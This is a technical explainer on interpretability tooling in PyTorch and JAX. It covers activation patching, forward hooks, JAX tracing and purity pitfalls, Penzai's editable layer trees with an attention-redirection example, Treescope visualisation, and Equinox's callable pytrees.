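# Functional and JAX-based model representations for interpretability research

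## Background: forward passes, hooks and pure functions

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of this work involves inspecting the values a network computes between input and output, and changing some of them to see what depends on them. Ordinary model code makes both tasks awkward. *Penzai + Treescope* (Johnson, 2024) attributes this to most codebases being designed for efficient training and inference, which don't require keeping intermediate results accessible.

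Researchers have built several libraries to get around this. Libraries for PyTorch, a framework for building and running neural networks, mostly attach user functions to a running model. JAX, another such framework, restricts programs in ways that make this method hard to use, so its users have tried several alternatives. Johnson's library Penzai is the most thorough of these because it turns the model itself into a data structure that a researcher can print, search and rewrite. To choose between these designs, a researcher needs to know something about what a language model computes and how the two frameworks run it.

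### What a transformer block computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words or pieces of words). *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors go through a stack of blocks. A last step, the unembedding, converts the final vector at each position into a probability for every token that could come next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. To generate a second token, the program appends the first to the input and runs the model again.

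Every block has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer (also known as an MLP, for multilayer perceptron). In the notation of *Weight Patching* (2026), slightly simplified, a block takes the vectors $Z$ and computes

$$Z' = Z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(Z)), \qquad Z_{\text{next}} = Z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(Z')),$$

where Norm rescales each vector. Both layers only ever add to what is already there. After any number of blocks, then, the vector at a position equals the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it.

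The feed-forward layer handles each position separately. Attention is the part that moves information from one position to another, and it does so through several heads that work in parallel. For a single head, with $x_i$ as the (normalised) vector at position $i$, the steps are:

1. Compute a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$ at every position. The $W$ matrices are learned weights.
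2. Take the dot product of each query with each key, and apply a softmax, which turns each row of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The result is a table $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is how much position $i$ draws on position $j$.
3. Mix the values in those proportions: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
4. Multiply by an output matrix, $W_O r_i$, and add the result to the residual stream.

Language models of this kind also apply a causal mask, which sets $A_{ij}$ to zero wherever $j$ comes after $i$, so that no position can use later text. The entries of $A$ are called attention weights. The name can be confusing because the model computes them afresh for every input, while learned weights such as $W_Q$ stay fixed after training.

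The fastest implementation of a model is often not the easiest one to analyze. Elhage and colleagues treat attention heads as independent, with each head adding its own output to the residual stream. They note that the usual implementation instead stacks the $r$ vectors of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one big output matrix, which is mathematically equivalent but faster. This version never stores each head's contribution as a separate array, so a researcher who wants it has to reconstruct it.

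### Why researchers read and replace activations

An activation is any intermediate value that a model computes during a forward pass. The residual stream after block 20 is one, and so is a table of attention weights. (Lincroft and colleagues keep the word for the first kind.)

Reading activations shows what information is present. A popular method is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding step to the residual stream partway through the model, as if that were the final layer. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower", in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, is closest to "France", with "Paris" third. This suggests that the model uses the information, but doesn't prove it. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

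To find out what the model uses, a researcher has to make an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation or component. The best-known kind is activation patching, which needs three forward passes. The first runs a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris". The second runs a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". The third runs the target prompt again but replaces the activation at one layer and position with its counterpart from the source run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that one activation was enough to change the answer in this context. If it stays "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

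*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) traces patching to causal mediation analysis and counts it among the standard tools for localising behaviour in transformers. Earlier researchers used such methods to find where GPT models store factual associations. Some questions require finer-grained patching than the residual stream allows. In *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026), patching first showed that the residual stream at an early point in the answer had a large effect. The follow-up experiment then replaced attention weights and value vectors separately to learn how the information had got there. Such experiments need access to the attention layer's internal values.

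The speed of each run also matters, because a real study sweeps over layers, positions and prompt pairs. With 80 layers and a ten-token prompt, a single pair has 800 places to patch, and each patch needs its own forward pass, so a tool that slows the model down tenfold is a serious handicap.

### PyTorch modules and the forward hook

A PyTorch model is made of modules. PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) describes a module as a Python object that packages learned weights with a `forward()` method that does the computation. Modules can contain other modules, so a model forms a tree, and `named_modules()` walks through it and yields names such as `net.l0`.

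The module tree shows which modules a model has, but not what happens between them, because `forward()` can contain any Python code. For example, the PyTorch documentation has two small networks that both apply a linear layer, then a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero), then a second linear layer. The first network includes the ReLU as a module, while the second calls it as a function inside `forward()`. The sequence of operations is the same, but the second network's tree contains only the two linear layers.

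A hook is a user function that the framework calls at a set point in the forward pass, and that may read or replace a value there. This one records the output of a block:

```python
outputs = []

def record(module, inputs, output):
    outputs.append(output)

handle = model.blocks[3].register_forward_hook(record)
model(tokens)
handle.remove()
```

After the run, `outputs` holds the output of block 3. If `record` returned a value, PyTorch would pass that value to the rest of the model in place of the block's output, and the same few lines would perform an intervention. Neither use requires changing the model's source code. Hooks work because, as *PyTorch hooks Part 2* describes, a module's author writes `forward()`, but users run the module through `__call__()`, which runs the hooks around `forward()`.

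Forward hooks are very convenient, but they have two limits. A hook applies at the boundary of a module, so it can't reach the ReLU in the second network above, or a softmax written as a function call inside an attention layer. A hook is also state that stays on the module until someone removes it, so a forgotten hook keeps altering every later run. PyTorch can also attach one hook to all modules at once, but the reference page for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* carries a warning that this adds global state and is meant only for debugging and profiling.

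### JAX: transformations and tracing

JAX has an array interface much like that of NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, but it adds transformations, which take a function and return a new one. Interpretability researchers use four of them constantly.

`jax.grad` takes a function that outputs a single number and returns a function that computes its gradient, the rate at which that number changes with each input. Given a function $f$, an input $x$ and a direction $v$, `jax.jvp` returns $f(x)$ and $\partial f(x)\,v$, the rate at which the output changes as the input moves along $v$. According to JAX's guide to automatic differentiation, a `jvp` takes about three times as much arithmetic as the plain function, and its memory use doesn't grow with the depth of the computation, whereas the method behind `grad` needs more memory for deeper computations. `jax.vmap` converts a function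 written for one example into one that handles a whole batch, which JAX's *Automatic vectorization* demonstrates with a convolution. This could allow a patching sweep to be done in one batched run instead of many separate ones. `jax.jit` compiles a function so that it runs faster.

All four need access to the operations inside the function. JAX gets this access by tracing, which means running the Python code on placeholder values called tracers. A tracer has the shape and number type of an array but, under `jit`, no numbers. As the code runs, JAX notes each array operation applied to the tracers. Under `jit`, this produces a list of primitive operations called the jaxpr. JAX's *Autodidax* (2021), a tutorial that rebuilds the core of the library from scratch, describes transforming a function as choosing to "interpret differently" those primitives. Under `jvp`, for instance, applying sine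 to $x$ becomes two computations, one for $\sin x$ and one for $\cos x$ times the incoming rate of change.

The first call to a function wrapped in `jit` traces it, and the XLA compiler turns the jaxpr into machine code for the processor in use. JAX keeps this code and reuses it for later calls with inputs of the same shape and type, without running the Python function again. In an example from JAX's *Just-in-time compilation*, a simple function applied to a million numbers took 5.67 milliseconds uncompiled and 0.66 milliseconds compiled.

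Tracing restricts how people can use Python `if` statements. An `if` that tests the value of a traced array raises an error, because the array has no value yet. An intervention such as "replace this activation if its magnitude exceeds a threshold" therefore needs one of JAX's own conditional operations. An `if` that tests the array's shape works, but the jaxpr contains only the branch that ran.

The larger restriction is that functions have to be pure. A pure function computes its result only from its arguments and changes nothing outside itself. JAX mostly doesn't enforce this, and it often can't detect an impure function, which may then fail silently.

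### The list that stops filling

Consider a function that saves an intermediate value to a list outside itself, as the PyTorch hook did:

```python
saved = []

def f(x):
    h = x * x
    saved.append(h)
    return h + 1
```

Without compilation, `f(3.0)` returns 10 and `f(4.0)` returns 17, and `saved` then contains 9 and 16. If we then empty the list, compile the function with `g = jax.jit(f)`, and make the same two calls with `g`, the return values are the same. But `saved` now contains a single tracer, which prints as something like `JitTracer(~float32[])`, instead of two numbers.

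The first call traced the function. Python ran the `append` line during that trace, when `h` was a placeholder, so it added the placeholder to the list. The jaxpr recorded the multiplication and the addition but not the `append`, which isn't an array operation. The second call used the compiled code, so it didn't change the list. An input of a new shape would trigger a new trace and add one more placeholder. Calculating with a leftover placeholder raises an error.

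Impure code can also go wrong when a function reads a value from outside. JAX's *Stateful computations* has a counter object whose method adds one to a stored number and returns the result. Three ordinary calls return 1, 2, 3, but three calls to the compiled method return 1, 1, 1. This happens because JAX treats the stored number as a constant when it traces the method, and builds that constant into the compiled code.

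The two examples explain most of the problems with hooks in JAX. A recording hook that appends to a shared list collects placeholders. A patching hook that looks up its replacement value in a global variable keeps using the value it read on the first call, even if the researcher later updates the variable. A hook attached after compilation never runs. Johnson objects to hook-based interfaces in JAX because they rely on global state, which is hard to combine with purely functional transformations. But a hook works if it is in place before the trace and only computes a new array from the old one, because JAX then records its operations along with the rest of the model.

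The remedy in the JAX documentation is to make the state explicit. If `f` ends with `return h + 1, h`, the intermediate value `h` is an ordinary output, and compilation leaves it intact. This is easy in a three-line function, but when the value is five function calls deep in a model, every function on the way up has to return it too. Much of the purpose of the JAX libraries is to spare researchers this work.

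### Two meanings of "model as data"

A function that can't keep anything outside itself has to take a model's weights as an argument. JAX makes this practical with pytrees, which are nested containers, such as lists and dictionaries, with arrays or other values at their leaves. JAX can flatten a pytree into a list of leaves and rebuild it. In JAX's *Pytrees*, a three-layer network is a list of three dictionaries, each with entries for weights and biases. One call to `jax.tree.map` applies a function to every array in the list, and `jax.grad` returns the gradients in the same structure. Programmers can also register their own classes as pytrees. JAX's *Custom pytree nodes* explains how to divide a class's fields into data, which JAX traces, and fixed metadata, which becomes part of the structure's description.

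The weights in that example are data, so a researcher can print them, count them or set half of them to zero. The forward pass is a separate Python function with a loop that multiplies, adds and applies a ReLU, so a search through the pytree won't find the ReLU. Flax, a neural network library for JAX, has a similar separation in its older interface, Linen, which keeps the weights in one structure and the module code in another. The Flax developers acknowledge that this made it hard to replace parts of a model, since users had to keep the two consistent by hand.

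Penzai (2024) also puts the steps of the forward pass into the tree. Its documentation shows a network of the same type as a list of layers, where the ReLU has its own entry between two linear steps. A user can search for the ReLU and insert a new step after it. The attention object likewise has five child layers: three compute the queries, keys and values, the fourth turns queries and keys into attention weights, and the fifth turns weights and values into the output. The softmax is an entry inside the fourth layer. The attention object itself only routes data between these layers.

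Models in both senses are pytrees, so the two senses are easy to confuse. A class can be a valid pytree and still compute its softmax inside a Python method, where a search of the tree won't find it. PyTorch's module tree falls in between, because it contains only the steps that the model's author chose to write as modules. A jaxpr is arguably a third case. It lists every array operation in the forward pass, but JAX generates it after the model is written, for inputs of one particular shape, and describes the computation in terms of multiplications and exponentials instead of heads and layers.

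### The common task

One small experiment is enough to bring out how the approaches differ. It has two parts:

1. Run a transformer on a prompt and record the attention weights of one block, for all of its heads.
2. Run the same prompt again with one head of that block forced to attend only to the first token, leave the other heads alone, and see how the model's predictions change.

Take a prompt of three tokens, and suppose the chosen head has the attention weights in the middle column:

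| Position | Weights on tokens 1, 2, 3 before | Weights after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.7, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |

Before the change, the head's mixed value at position 3 is $0.2v_1 + 0.3v_2 + 0.5v_3$. Afterwards it is $v_1$ at every position, so the head adds the same vector $W_O v_1$ to the residual stream everywhere. The first row does not change, because the causal mask already allowed the first token to attend only to itself. You can therefore check any implementation by confirming that the model's prediction at position 1 has not changed.

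The task is awkward to carry out because the attention weights exist only between the softmax and the multiplication by the values. A hook on the output of the attention layer runs too late, since by then the layer has already applied the weights and combined the heads. Editing the learned weights doesn't work either. For example, setting the head's query matrix and any query bias to zero makes every score equal, so the head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can reach, but the experiment requires all of it to go to the first token.

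## The case for an editable forward pass: Penzai

In a Penzai model, the softmax that produces the attention weights is an object in a list. Researchers often need to access those weights before the model multiplies them by the values, which can be awkward, but in Penzai they can do this by inserting a new object right after the softmax.

Johnson, who wrote Penzai at Google DeepMind, considers a researcher who wants to change a model that somebody else trained. The researcher has to find an activation before changing it, and Johnson complains that each existing library has its own conventions and syntax for locating one. Penzai breaks the model object into small pieces with descriptive names and lets people rearrange them. If the object lists every step of the computation, a step added to it will run along with the others. Without using hooks, a researcher can print the model to see where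 a change should go, make the change, and print the model again to check it.

"Every step" is a strong condition, though, and a PyTorch module tree doesn't generally meet it. Penzai relies on a set of rules for writing layers, so Johnson's argument depends on how good those rules are.

### The design rules

The documentation for Penzai uses a small network that takes 8 numbers, passes them through two hidden layers of 32, and returns 8. The network is stored as a list of five sublayers, with three affine layers (a matrix multiplication plus a bias) alternating with two ReLUs. Each affine layer is itself a list of three operations. `Linear` multiplies by the weights, `RenameAxes` relabels the result, and `AddBias` adds the bias. Printing the full network shows all eleven steps in the order they run.

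Every layer is a frozen dataclass, a Python class that declares its fields in advance and doesn't let anyone reassign them. The declared fields let a printer show everything the layer holds. Since nobody can reassign them, an edit always produces a new object, and a researcher can keep several variants of a model side by side. Penzai also registers each layer class as a pytree, so JAX's functions for walking through trees work on whole models. Penzai's *Changes in the V2 API* explains that weights and saved state are exceptions to immutability, which the library has kept in mutable variable objects at the leaves since its second version.

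Every layer takes one main input, usually the output of the layer before it, and a set of keyword arguments called side inputs, such as token positions or an attention mask. A layer that needs two values, like the step that combines queries with keys, takes them as a pair. Parent layers pass the same side inputs to all their children, and each child ignores the ones it doesn't need. With this convention, there is only one way to run two layers in order, and a user can insert a third between them without changing either one's code. In ordinary model code, an attention method might take four arguments and return two, and anyone inserting a step has to match that signature.

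Penzai's layers also avoid `if` statements while the model runs. In many codebases, a single attention class covers several variants and checks a flag to decide which one to compute. Printing the object shows the flag, but you have to read the source code to learn what the flag does. In Penzai, each variant has its own arrangement of layers, generally with one path through the code. This also lets JAX's `jit` compile the layer without running into an `if` that depends on a traced value.

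A Penzai model keeps little of its configuration after it is built. The `from_config` method takes settings such as the layer sizes and the activation function and builds the sublayers from them, but it doesn't store the settings on the finished network. If it did, they could be wrong after an edit, such as deleting the second ReLU. Any settings that are kept are stored only on the sublayers that use them, so the choice of ReLU is a field of the two ReLU sublayers. The documentation shows how little the `MLP` class does after construction by replacing it with `Sequential`, a generic layer that runs a list of sublayers in order, without changing the network's behavior.

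Penzai usually implements different modes of computation, such as scoring a text and generating one, as different classes. A researcher switches modes by swapping layers in the tree, using the same tool as for any other edit.

### The Attention combinator

A combinator is a layer that only runs its child layers and routes values between them. `Sequential` is the simplest. `Residual` runs its child and adds the result to its input, which is the "$Z + \ldots$" in the equations for a transformer block. `BranchAndMultiplyTogether` runs several children on the same input and multiplies their outputs.

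In the code of `Attention` below, slightly shortened, the comments list the main steps that each of its five children contains in Gemma 7B, an open-weights language model from Google:

```python
class Attention(Layer):
    input_to_query: Layer        # Linear, ApplyRoPE, ConstantRescale
    input_to_key: Layer          # Linear, ApplyRoPE
    input_to_value: Layer        # Linear
    query_key_to_attn: Layer     # NamedEinsum, causal mask, Softmax
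    attn_value_to_output: Layer  # NamedEinsum, Linear

    def __call__(self, x, **side):
        q = self.input_to_query(x, **side)
        k = self.input_to_key(x, **side)
        v = self.input_to_value(x, **side)
        weights = self.query_key_to_attn((q, k), **side)
        return self.attn_value_to_output((weights, v), **side)
```

The class has no weights of its own and doesn't compute the dot products itself. `NamedEinsum` does that, once to score queries against keys and once to mix the values. Johnson points out that the same class therefore works for many kinds of attention, as two common variants show.

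Rotary position embeddings encode each token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle that depends on that position. In Penzai, the `ApplyRoPE` step performs this rotation, using token positions from the side inputs. A model without rotary embeddings omits this step from the two lists. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. The layers that compute keys and values produce fewer heads, and the two `NamedEinsum` steps must pair each group of query heads with the keys and values it shares. Both changes happen inside the children. The five lines of `__call__` stay the same because they pass along whatever arrays they receive.

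Whole blocks can differ in the same way. The GPT-NeoX architecture runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel on the same input, while Llama runs them one after the other in two residual steps. Llama's feed-forward layer also multiplies two branches together, unlike GPT-NeoX's. Johnson builds both blocks by arranging the same combinators, where another library might write two block classes or one class with flags.

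The model object still hides some of the computation. The routing in `Attention` is Python code, so a researcher who wants the attention weights to also depend on the values must write a replacement class. A printed model lists `Softmax` but not the exponentials and division inside it, and the name `ApplyRoPE` doesn't explain the method to a reader who doesn't already know it. Johnson's one-to-one correspondence between the object and the computation holds at the level of layers. This is probably the right level for most interpretability questions, because hypotheses tend to be about heads and attention weights.

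### Finding and changing parts with `pz.select`

`pz.select` is Penzai's selector, a tool that picks out parts of a tree and returns an edited copy. An edit is a chain of method calls, each of which works on what the previous one selected:

1. `pz.select(model)` starts with the whole model as the only selected item.
2. `.at_instances_of(pz.nn.Attention)` narrows the selection to the attention layers, of which Gemma 7B has 28.
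3. `.pick_nth_selected(5)` keeps the sixth of them, since the count starts at zero.
4. `.at_instances_of(pz.nn.Softmax)` searches inside that one layer and finds its softmax.
5. `.insert_after(new_layer)` returns a copy of the model in which `new_layer` follows the softmax.

Nothing changes until the last step, so a researcher can print the selection first to check that it covers the right part. Penzai's *Selectors and Selections* (2024) describes several other ways to narrow a search. `.at(...)` takes a function that picks out a part by position, and `.where(...)` keeps only the parts that satisfy a condition. Researchers can combine these methods freely. For example, they can select all attention layers, move to the `input_to_query` child of each, and then find the `Linear` layers inside, which excludes the key and value weights.

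`.set(...)` replaces the selected parts with a given value, `.apply(...)` replaces each part with the result of calling a function on it, and `.remove_from_parent()` deletes them. Insertion and deletion only work on elements of a list or tuple. A researcher can delete the softmax because it is an entry in a `Sequential`, but can only replace `input_to_query` because it is a named field that `Attention` always calls.

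A type-based search returns only the outermost matches, because a selection can't contain one part nested inside another. Searching a transformer for `Sequential` will therefore miss the many small ones inside its blocks if a larger one encloses them. A search that matches nothing doesn't raise an error, so the edit changes nothing and the "patched" model behaves like the original. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that the head being patched doesn't matter. Adding `.assert_count_is(1)` to the chain guards against empty matches.

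### The common task in Penzai

Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial notebook that looks for heads that copy repeated text, contains nearly all the code that the common task needs. The version here adapts it to one head in one block. The first half records the attention weights:

```python
spot = (
    pz.select(model)
    .at_instances_of(pz.nn.Attention)
    .pick_nth_selected(5)
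    .at_instances_of(pz.nn.Softmax)
    .assert_count_is(1)
)

@pz.pytree_dataclass
class Record(pz.nn.Layer):
    box: pz.StateVariable

    def __call__(self, weights, /, **side):
        self.box.value = weights
        return weights

box = pz.StateVariable(None)
recording_model = spot.insert_after(Record(box))
before = recording_model(tokens)
```

`Record` receives the softmax output, stores it, and returns it unchanged, so the predictions in `before` are those of the original model. A `StateVariable` is a container that a layer can modify, and Penzai can pass its contents safely through JAX's transformations. After the run, `box.value` holds the weights of all 16 heads. Recording every block requires a separate container for each softmax. `.insert_after` would put the same container after every softmax, so the notebook uses a related method, `.apply_and_inline`, which runs a function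 to build a new layer for each match.

The second half redirects head 3:

```python
@pz.pytree_dataclass
class AttendToFirst(pz.nn.Layer):
    keep: pz.nx.NamedArray   # 1 leaves a head alone, 0 redirects it

    def __call__(self, weights, /, **side):
        n = weights.named_shape["kv_seq"]
        row = jnp.zeros(n, weights.dtype).at[0].set(1.0)
        first = pz.nx.wrap(row).tag("kv_seq")
        return first + self.keep * (weights - first)

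keep = pz.nx.wrap(jnp.ones(16).at[3].set(0.0)).tag("heads")
patched_model = spot.insert_after(AttendToFirst(keep))
after = patched_model(tokens)
```

Let $a$ be one row of a head's attention weights, $e$ the row $(1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, and $m$ the head's entry in `keep`. The layer returns

$$e + m\,(a - e).$$

With $m = 1$ this is $a$, and with $m = 0$ it is $e$. Values in between give a mixture, so $m = 0.5$ turns the row $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$ into $(0.6, 0.15, 0.25)$. An on/off switch would be enough for the common task, but a continuous mask lets a researcher compute gradients with respect to the mask and estimate the effect of every head at once.

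The formula loses a little precision. For a head with $m = 1$, the computer subtracts 1 from the weight on the first token and then adds it back, which introduces a rounding error. In float32, the number format used for activations in the notebook, the error is less than a ten-millionth. In the coarser bfloat16 format, a weight of 0.001 on the first token would become 0, so heads that were meant to stay the same would change slightly. Choosing between the two rows with `jnp.where` avoids the problem but gives up the intermediate settings of $m$.

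Comparing `before` with `after` finishes the experiment, and the predictions at the first position should agree.

### What the copy shares with the original

After these edits, there are three models in memory: `model`, `recording_model` and `patched_model`. Calling `model(tokens)` still runs the original computation. Unlike with a PyTorch hook, the researcher has nothing to detach afterwards.

Three copies of a large language model would normally be impossible on one device. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up about 14 GB, and the notebook asks for an accelerator with at least 24 GB, so even two full copies might not fit. But `pz.select` reuses the parts of the structure that an edit doesn't touch, so all three models use the same weight arrays in accelerator memory. What each edit adds is a few small Python objects and the 16 numbers in `keep`. (The activations of each run still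 need their own memory, as does anything a `Record` layer stores.)

Penzai's *Guide* describes all edits as modified copies that share the original's parameters. Interpretability researchers usually want this, but training one copy can change the weights of the others unless the researcher freezes the weights first.

Swapping in a different class works through the same mechanism. When a language model generates text, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same from one step to the next, so fast implementations store them in a cache instead of computing them again for every new token. Penzai has a separate class for this, `KVCachingAttention`, and one chain converts a model:

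```python
generator = (
    pz.select(patched_model)
    .at_instances_of(pz.nn.Attention)
    .apply(lambda old: pz.nn.KVCachingAttention.from_uncached(
        old, **cache_settings))
)
```

`from_uncached` moves the children of each `Attention` into a caching version and discards the old wrapper. It doesn't rebuild the children, so the `AttendToFirst` layer stays right after the softmax. A researcher can therefore develop an intervention on single forward passes and then use it while the model generates text at normal speed. In a codebase with separate functions for scoring and cached generation, they might have to add the intervention twice and check that both versions did the same thing.

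### Named axes

The line `first + self.keep * (weights - first)` combines three arrays of different shapes. `keep` has one number per head, `first` has one per token, and `weights` has one for each combination of head, query position and key position. Penzai matches the axes by name, so the researcher doesn't have to know the order of the axes in `weights` or insert dummy axes into the other two, as ordinary arrays would require.

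A `NamedArray` wraps an ordinary JAX array and gives each axis either a position or a name. `.tag(...)` names the positional axes, and `.untag(...)` turns named axes back into positional ones. `pz.nx.nmap` converts an ordinary JAX function into one that operates only on the positional axes and is vectorized over all the named ones. It uses `jax.vmap` but infers which axes to map over from the names, so the caller doesn't have to specify them.

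The tutorial on named axes in the Penzai (2024) documentation builds attention out of these operations. Its example has 10 positions and 4 heads, with 16 numbers in each query and key. To score the queries against the keys, it untags the axis of length 16 in both arrays and applies `nmap(jnp.dot)`, so `jnp.dot` receives two plain vectors of length 16. Both arrays have an axis called `heads`, so `nmap` pairs each query head with the matching key head. The position axes have different names, `query_seq` and `key_seq`, so `nmap` forms all 100 combinations of positions. If both were named `seq`, each query would be scored only against the key at its own position, and the result would have 40 scores instead of 400.

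The softmax then has to run along `key_seq`, so that each query's weights sum to one:

```python
weights = pz.nx.nmap(jax.nn.softmax)(
    scores.untag("key_seq"), axis=0
).tag("key_seq")
```

| Array | Positional shape | Named shape |
|---|---|---|
| `scores` | `()` | `query_seq: 10, heads: 4, key_seq: 10` |
| after `untag("key_seq")` | `(10,)` | `query_seq: 10, heads: 4` |
| after the softmax | `(10,)` | `query_seq: 10, heads: 4` |
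| after `tag("key_seq")` | `()` | `query_seq: 10, heads: 4, key_seq: 10` |

JAX's standard softmax function handles a single row of 10 numbers, and `nmap` extends it to the 40 rows. Other libraries provide a named version of each function. Haliax, a JAX library that partly inspired Penzai's design, has its own `dot`, `mean` and `argsort`, which take axis names as arguments. This shortens the code, but someone has to write a wrapper for every operation. In Penzai, the user untags and tags axes by hand, but any existing JAX function will work.

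The naming scheme also makes interventions less dependent on shape, because Penzai models can usually accept extra named axes that their authors didn't plan for. The induction-heads notebook develops its knockout on one prompt, then runs the same edited model on a batch of eight without changing the inserted layer. The same property could speed up the common task. Suppose `keep` has two axes, `case` and `heads`, each of length 16, with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. Each case redirects a different head, so a single forward pass should return the predictions of all 16 experiments along a new `case` axis. The layers before the intervention would run only once, while those after it would need 16 times the computation and activation memory.

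That flexibility can also let a typo go unnoticed. If someone mistyped `heads` as `head` in the mask, Penzai would treat `head` as a new batch axis. The model would probably run without an error and return 16 sets of predictions, 15 of them unmodified and one with every head in the block redirected. The extra axis would show up in the printed result, but a script that averaged over all axes might hide it.

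Named arrays also cause more routine problems. Calling `jnp.sum` directly on one raises an error, since most JAX functions accept only plain arrays. Two named arrays can also store the same axes in different orders, and JAX then treats them as pytrees with different structures. This can break loops that require the structure to stay the same, so Penzai has functions such as `order_as` to make the orders match.

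### Treescope

An editable model is of little use to someone who can't see what it contains, so Johnson designed Treescope together with Penzai. Treescope, now a separate package, replaces the standard display in Python notebooks with an interactive one, where users can click to fold or unfold each part of an object.

Printing a transformer in the ordinary way would fill many screens with numbers, so Treescope summarizes arrays. Its display of Gemma 7B shows the query weights of the first block on one line, with the axis names and sizes (16 heads, 3,072 embedding dimensions, 256 dimensions per head), a mean of roughly zero and a standard deviation of 0.0072. The user can expand the line to see a picture of the values. Treescope truncates large arrays by default. For the attention weights in the notebook, the picture covers only ten of the 16 heads and the first and last eight tokens, and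 a user looking for a pattern can easily overlook the truncation. `treescope.render_array` draws the whole array.

Each line of the display also has a button that copies the path to that part of the object as a short function, which the user can paste into `pz.select(model).at(...)`. This partly solves the problem Johnson started with, because a researcher can find a softmax by looking for it and then edit it without knowing the name of its class. But a pasted path depends on the exact layout of the model. If a later edit inserts a layer earlier in the same list, the path may lead to the wrong layer, whereas a search by type would still find the right one.

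Treescope's output is also Python code. Pressing `r` turns on roundtrip mode, which adds the full module name to every class. The documentation demonstrates this with the small example network. After its weights are replaced with labeled placeholders, the printed text can be pasted into a new cell and run to rebuild the same structure. Another function can then put the weights back. According to Johnson, this also works for models that the user has edited. The printed text could therefore serve as a precise record of an intervention, if the reader also has the code for any custom layers such as `AttendToFirst`.

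The rebuilding works because the design rules require everything to be stored in the fields. For other kinds of objects, Treescope is mainly a viewer. Google DeepMind's *Treescope* page lists support for PyTorch, the JAX libraries Equinox and Flax NNX, and plain JAX and NumPy arrays. A researcher can use it on such models without rewriting them, but it can only display the parts the model's author stored in the object.

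### Models written in other styles

The case so far applies only to models that follow Penzai's rules, and a researcher's model may well not. Google's official JAX code for Gemma, for example, uses Flax. Penzai's *Gemma From Scratch* (2024), a notebook written for the first version of the library, loads that code and prints the model with Treescope. The printout shows only the configuration, because Flax doesn't build the layers until someone runs the model with its weights. The object therefore contains no softmax to select.

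Penzai's developers have a partial answer, which is that the rules are conventions and the tools work separately. `pz.select`, for example, can edit any pytree, including one from another library. But the more important half of Penzai, the exposed forward pass, doesn't carry over to other models. When a model computes its softmax inside a method, `pz.select` can replace the whole attention layer but can't insert a step after the softmax.

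The notebook also uses a utility called `unflaxify` to convert models automatically. It runs the Flax model, intercepts each call to a Flax method, and wraps it as a Penzai layer. Researchers can then see the submodules, capture their inputs and outputs, and replace them. But the conversion can only be as detailed as the original code. A softmax called as a plain function inside the attention method stays hidden inside the wrapped layer, and the common task needs that step.

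After converting the model, the notebook rewrites Gemma in Penzai's own style, one piece at a time, and uses intermediate values to test each new piece. Someone has to do this work once for each architecture before the common task becomes a matter of inserting one layer, and any mistake in the rewriting would affect all the experiments that follow. The objection hardly matters for a team that plans to run hundreds of interventions on a model Penzai already includes, but it would be close to decisive for someone who needs a single measurement from a new architecture.

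## The case for plain parameter trees: Equinox and JAX libraries with hook points

Penzai makes the forward pass editable, but somebody has to rewrite each architecture first. Equinox, another JAX library, takes much less work. Its models are also pytrees, so a researcher can print them and replace their parts, but the computation stays in ordinary Python methods, which the researcher can't edit from outside.

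### Callable pytrees

PyTorch classes keep the weights next to the code that uses them, while JAX's pure functions take the weights as an argument. Flax and Haiku, an older JAX library, let people write classes and then convert them into functions. Kidger and Garcia (2021), in *Equinox*, showed that the conversion is unnecessary, because a Python method already takes its object as an argument:

```python
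class Linear(eqx.Module):
    weight: jax.Array
    bias: jax.Array

    def __call__(self, x):
        return self.weight @ x + self.bias
```

Python treats `layer(x)` as shorthand for `Linear.__call__(layer, x)`. If JAX can take `layer` apart as a pytree, then `__call__` is a pure function of the weights and the input. According to Equinox's *Getting started*, `eqx.Module` only registers the class as a pytree. As with any pytree, the gradient of a loss with respect to a `Linear` is another `Linear`.

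A model may also contain values that JAX can't trace. A feed-forward network might store its activation function in a field, for example, and `jax.jit` doesn't accept a function as an ordinary argument. Equinox handles this by filtering. `eqx.partition(model, eqx.is_array)` splits the model into two trees of the same shape, one holding the arrays and one holding everything else, with `None` in the gaps. Only the array tree goes through the transformation as traced data, and `eqx.combine` rejoins the two inside the transformed function. `eqx.filter_jit` and `eqx.filter_grad` do the splitting and merging automatically.

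Filtering affects how researchers should write interventions, because `filter_jit` traces arrays but treats other values as fixed and recompiles the function whenever one of those other values changes. If an intervention stores its target head as a Python integer, a sweep over 16 heads compiles the model 16 times. Storing the target as an array with one entry per head requires only one compilation.

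### Why its users prefer it

Kidger and Garcia mainly argue that Equinox adds no new abstractions to JAX. They judge a new feature by whether it could plausibly belong in JAX itself. The filtered transformations are a convenience that works on any pytree, and users can always partition a model by hand and call plain `jax.jit` instead. Someone who knows JAX and has seen a PyTorch class can therefore read an Equinox model almost immediately, without learning about combinators, side inputs or named axes.

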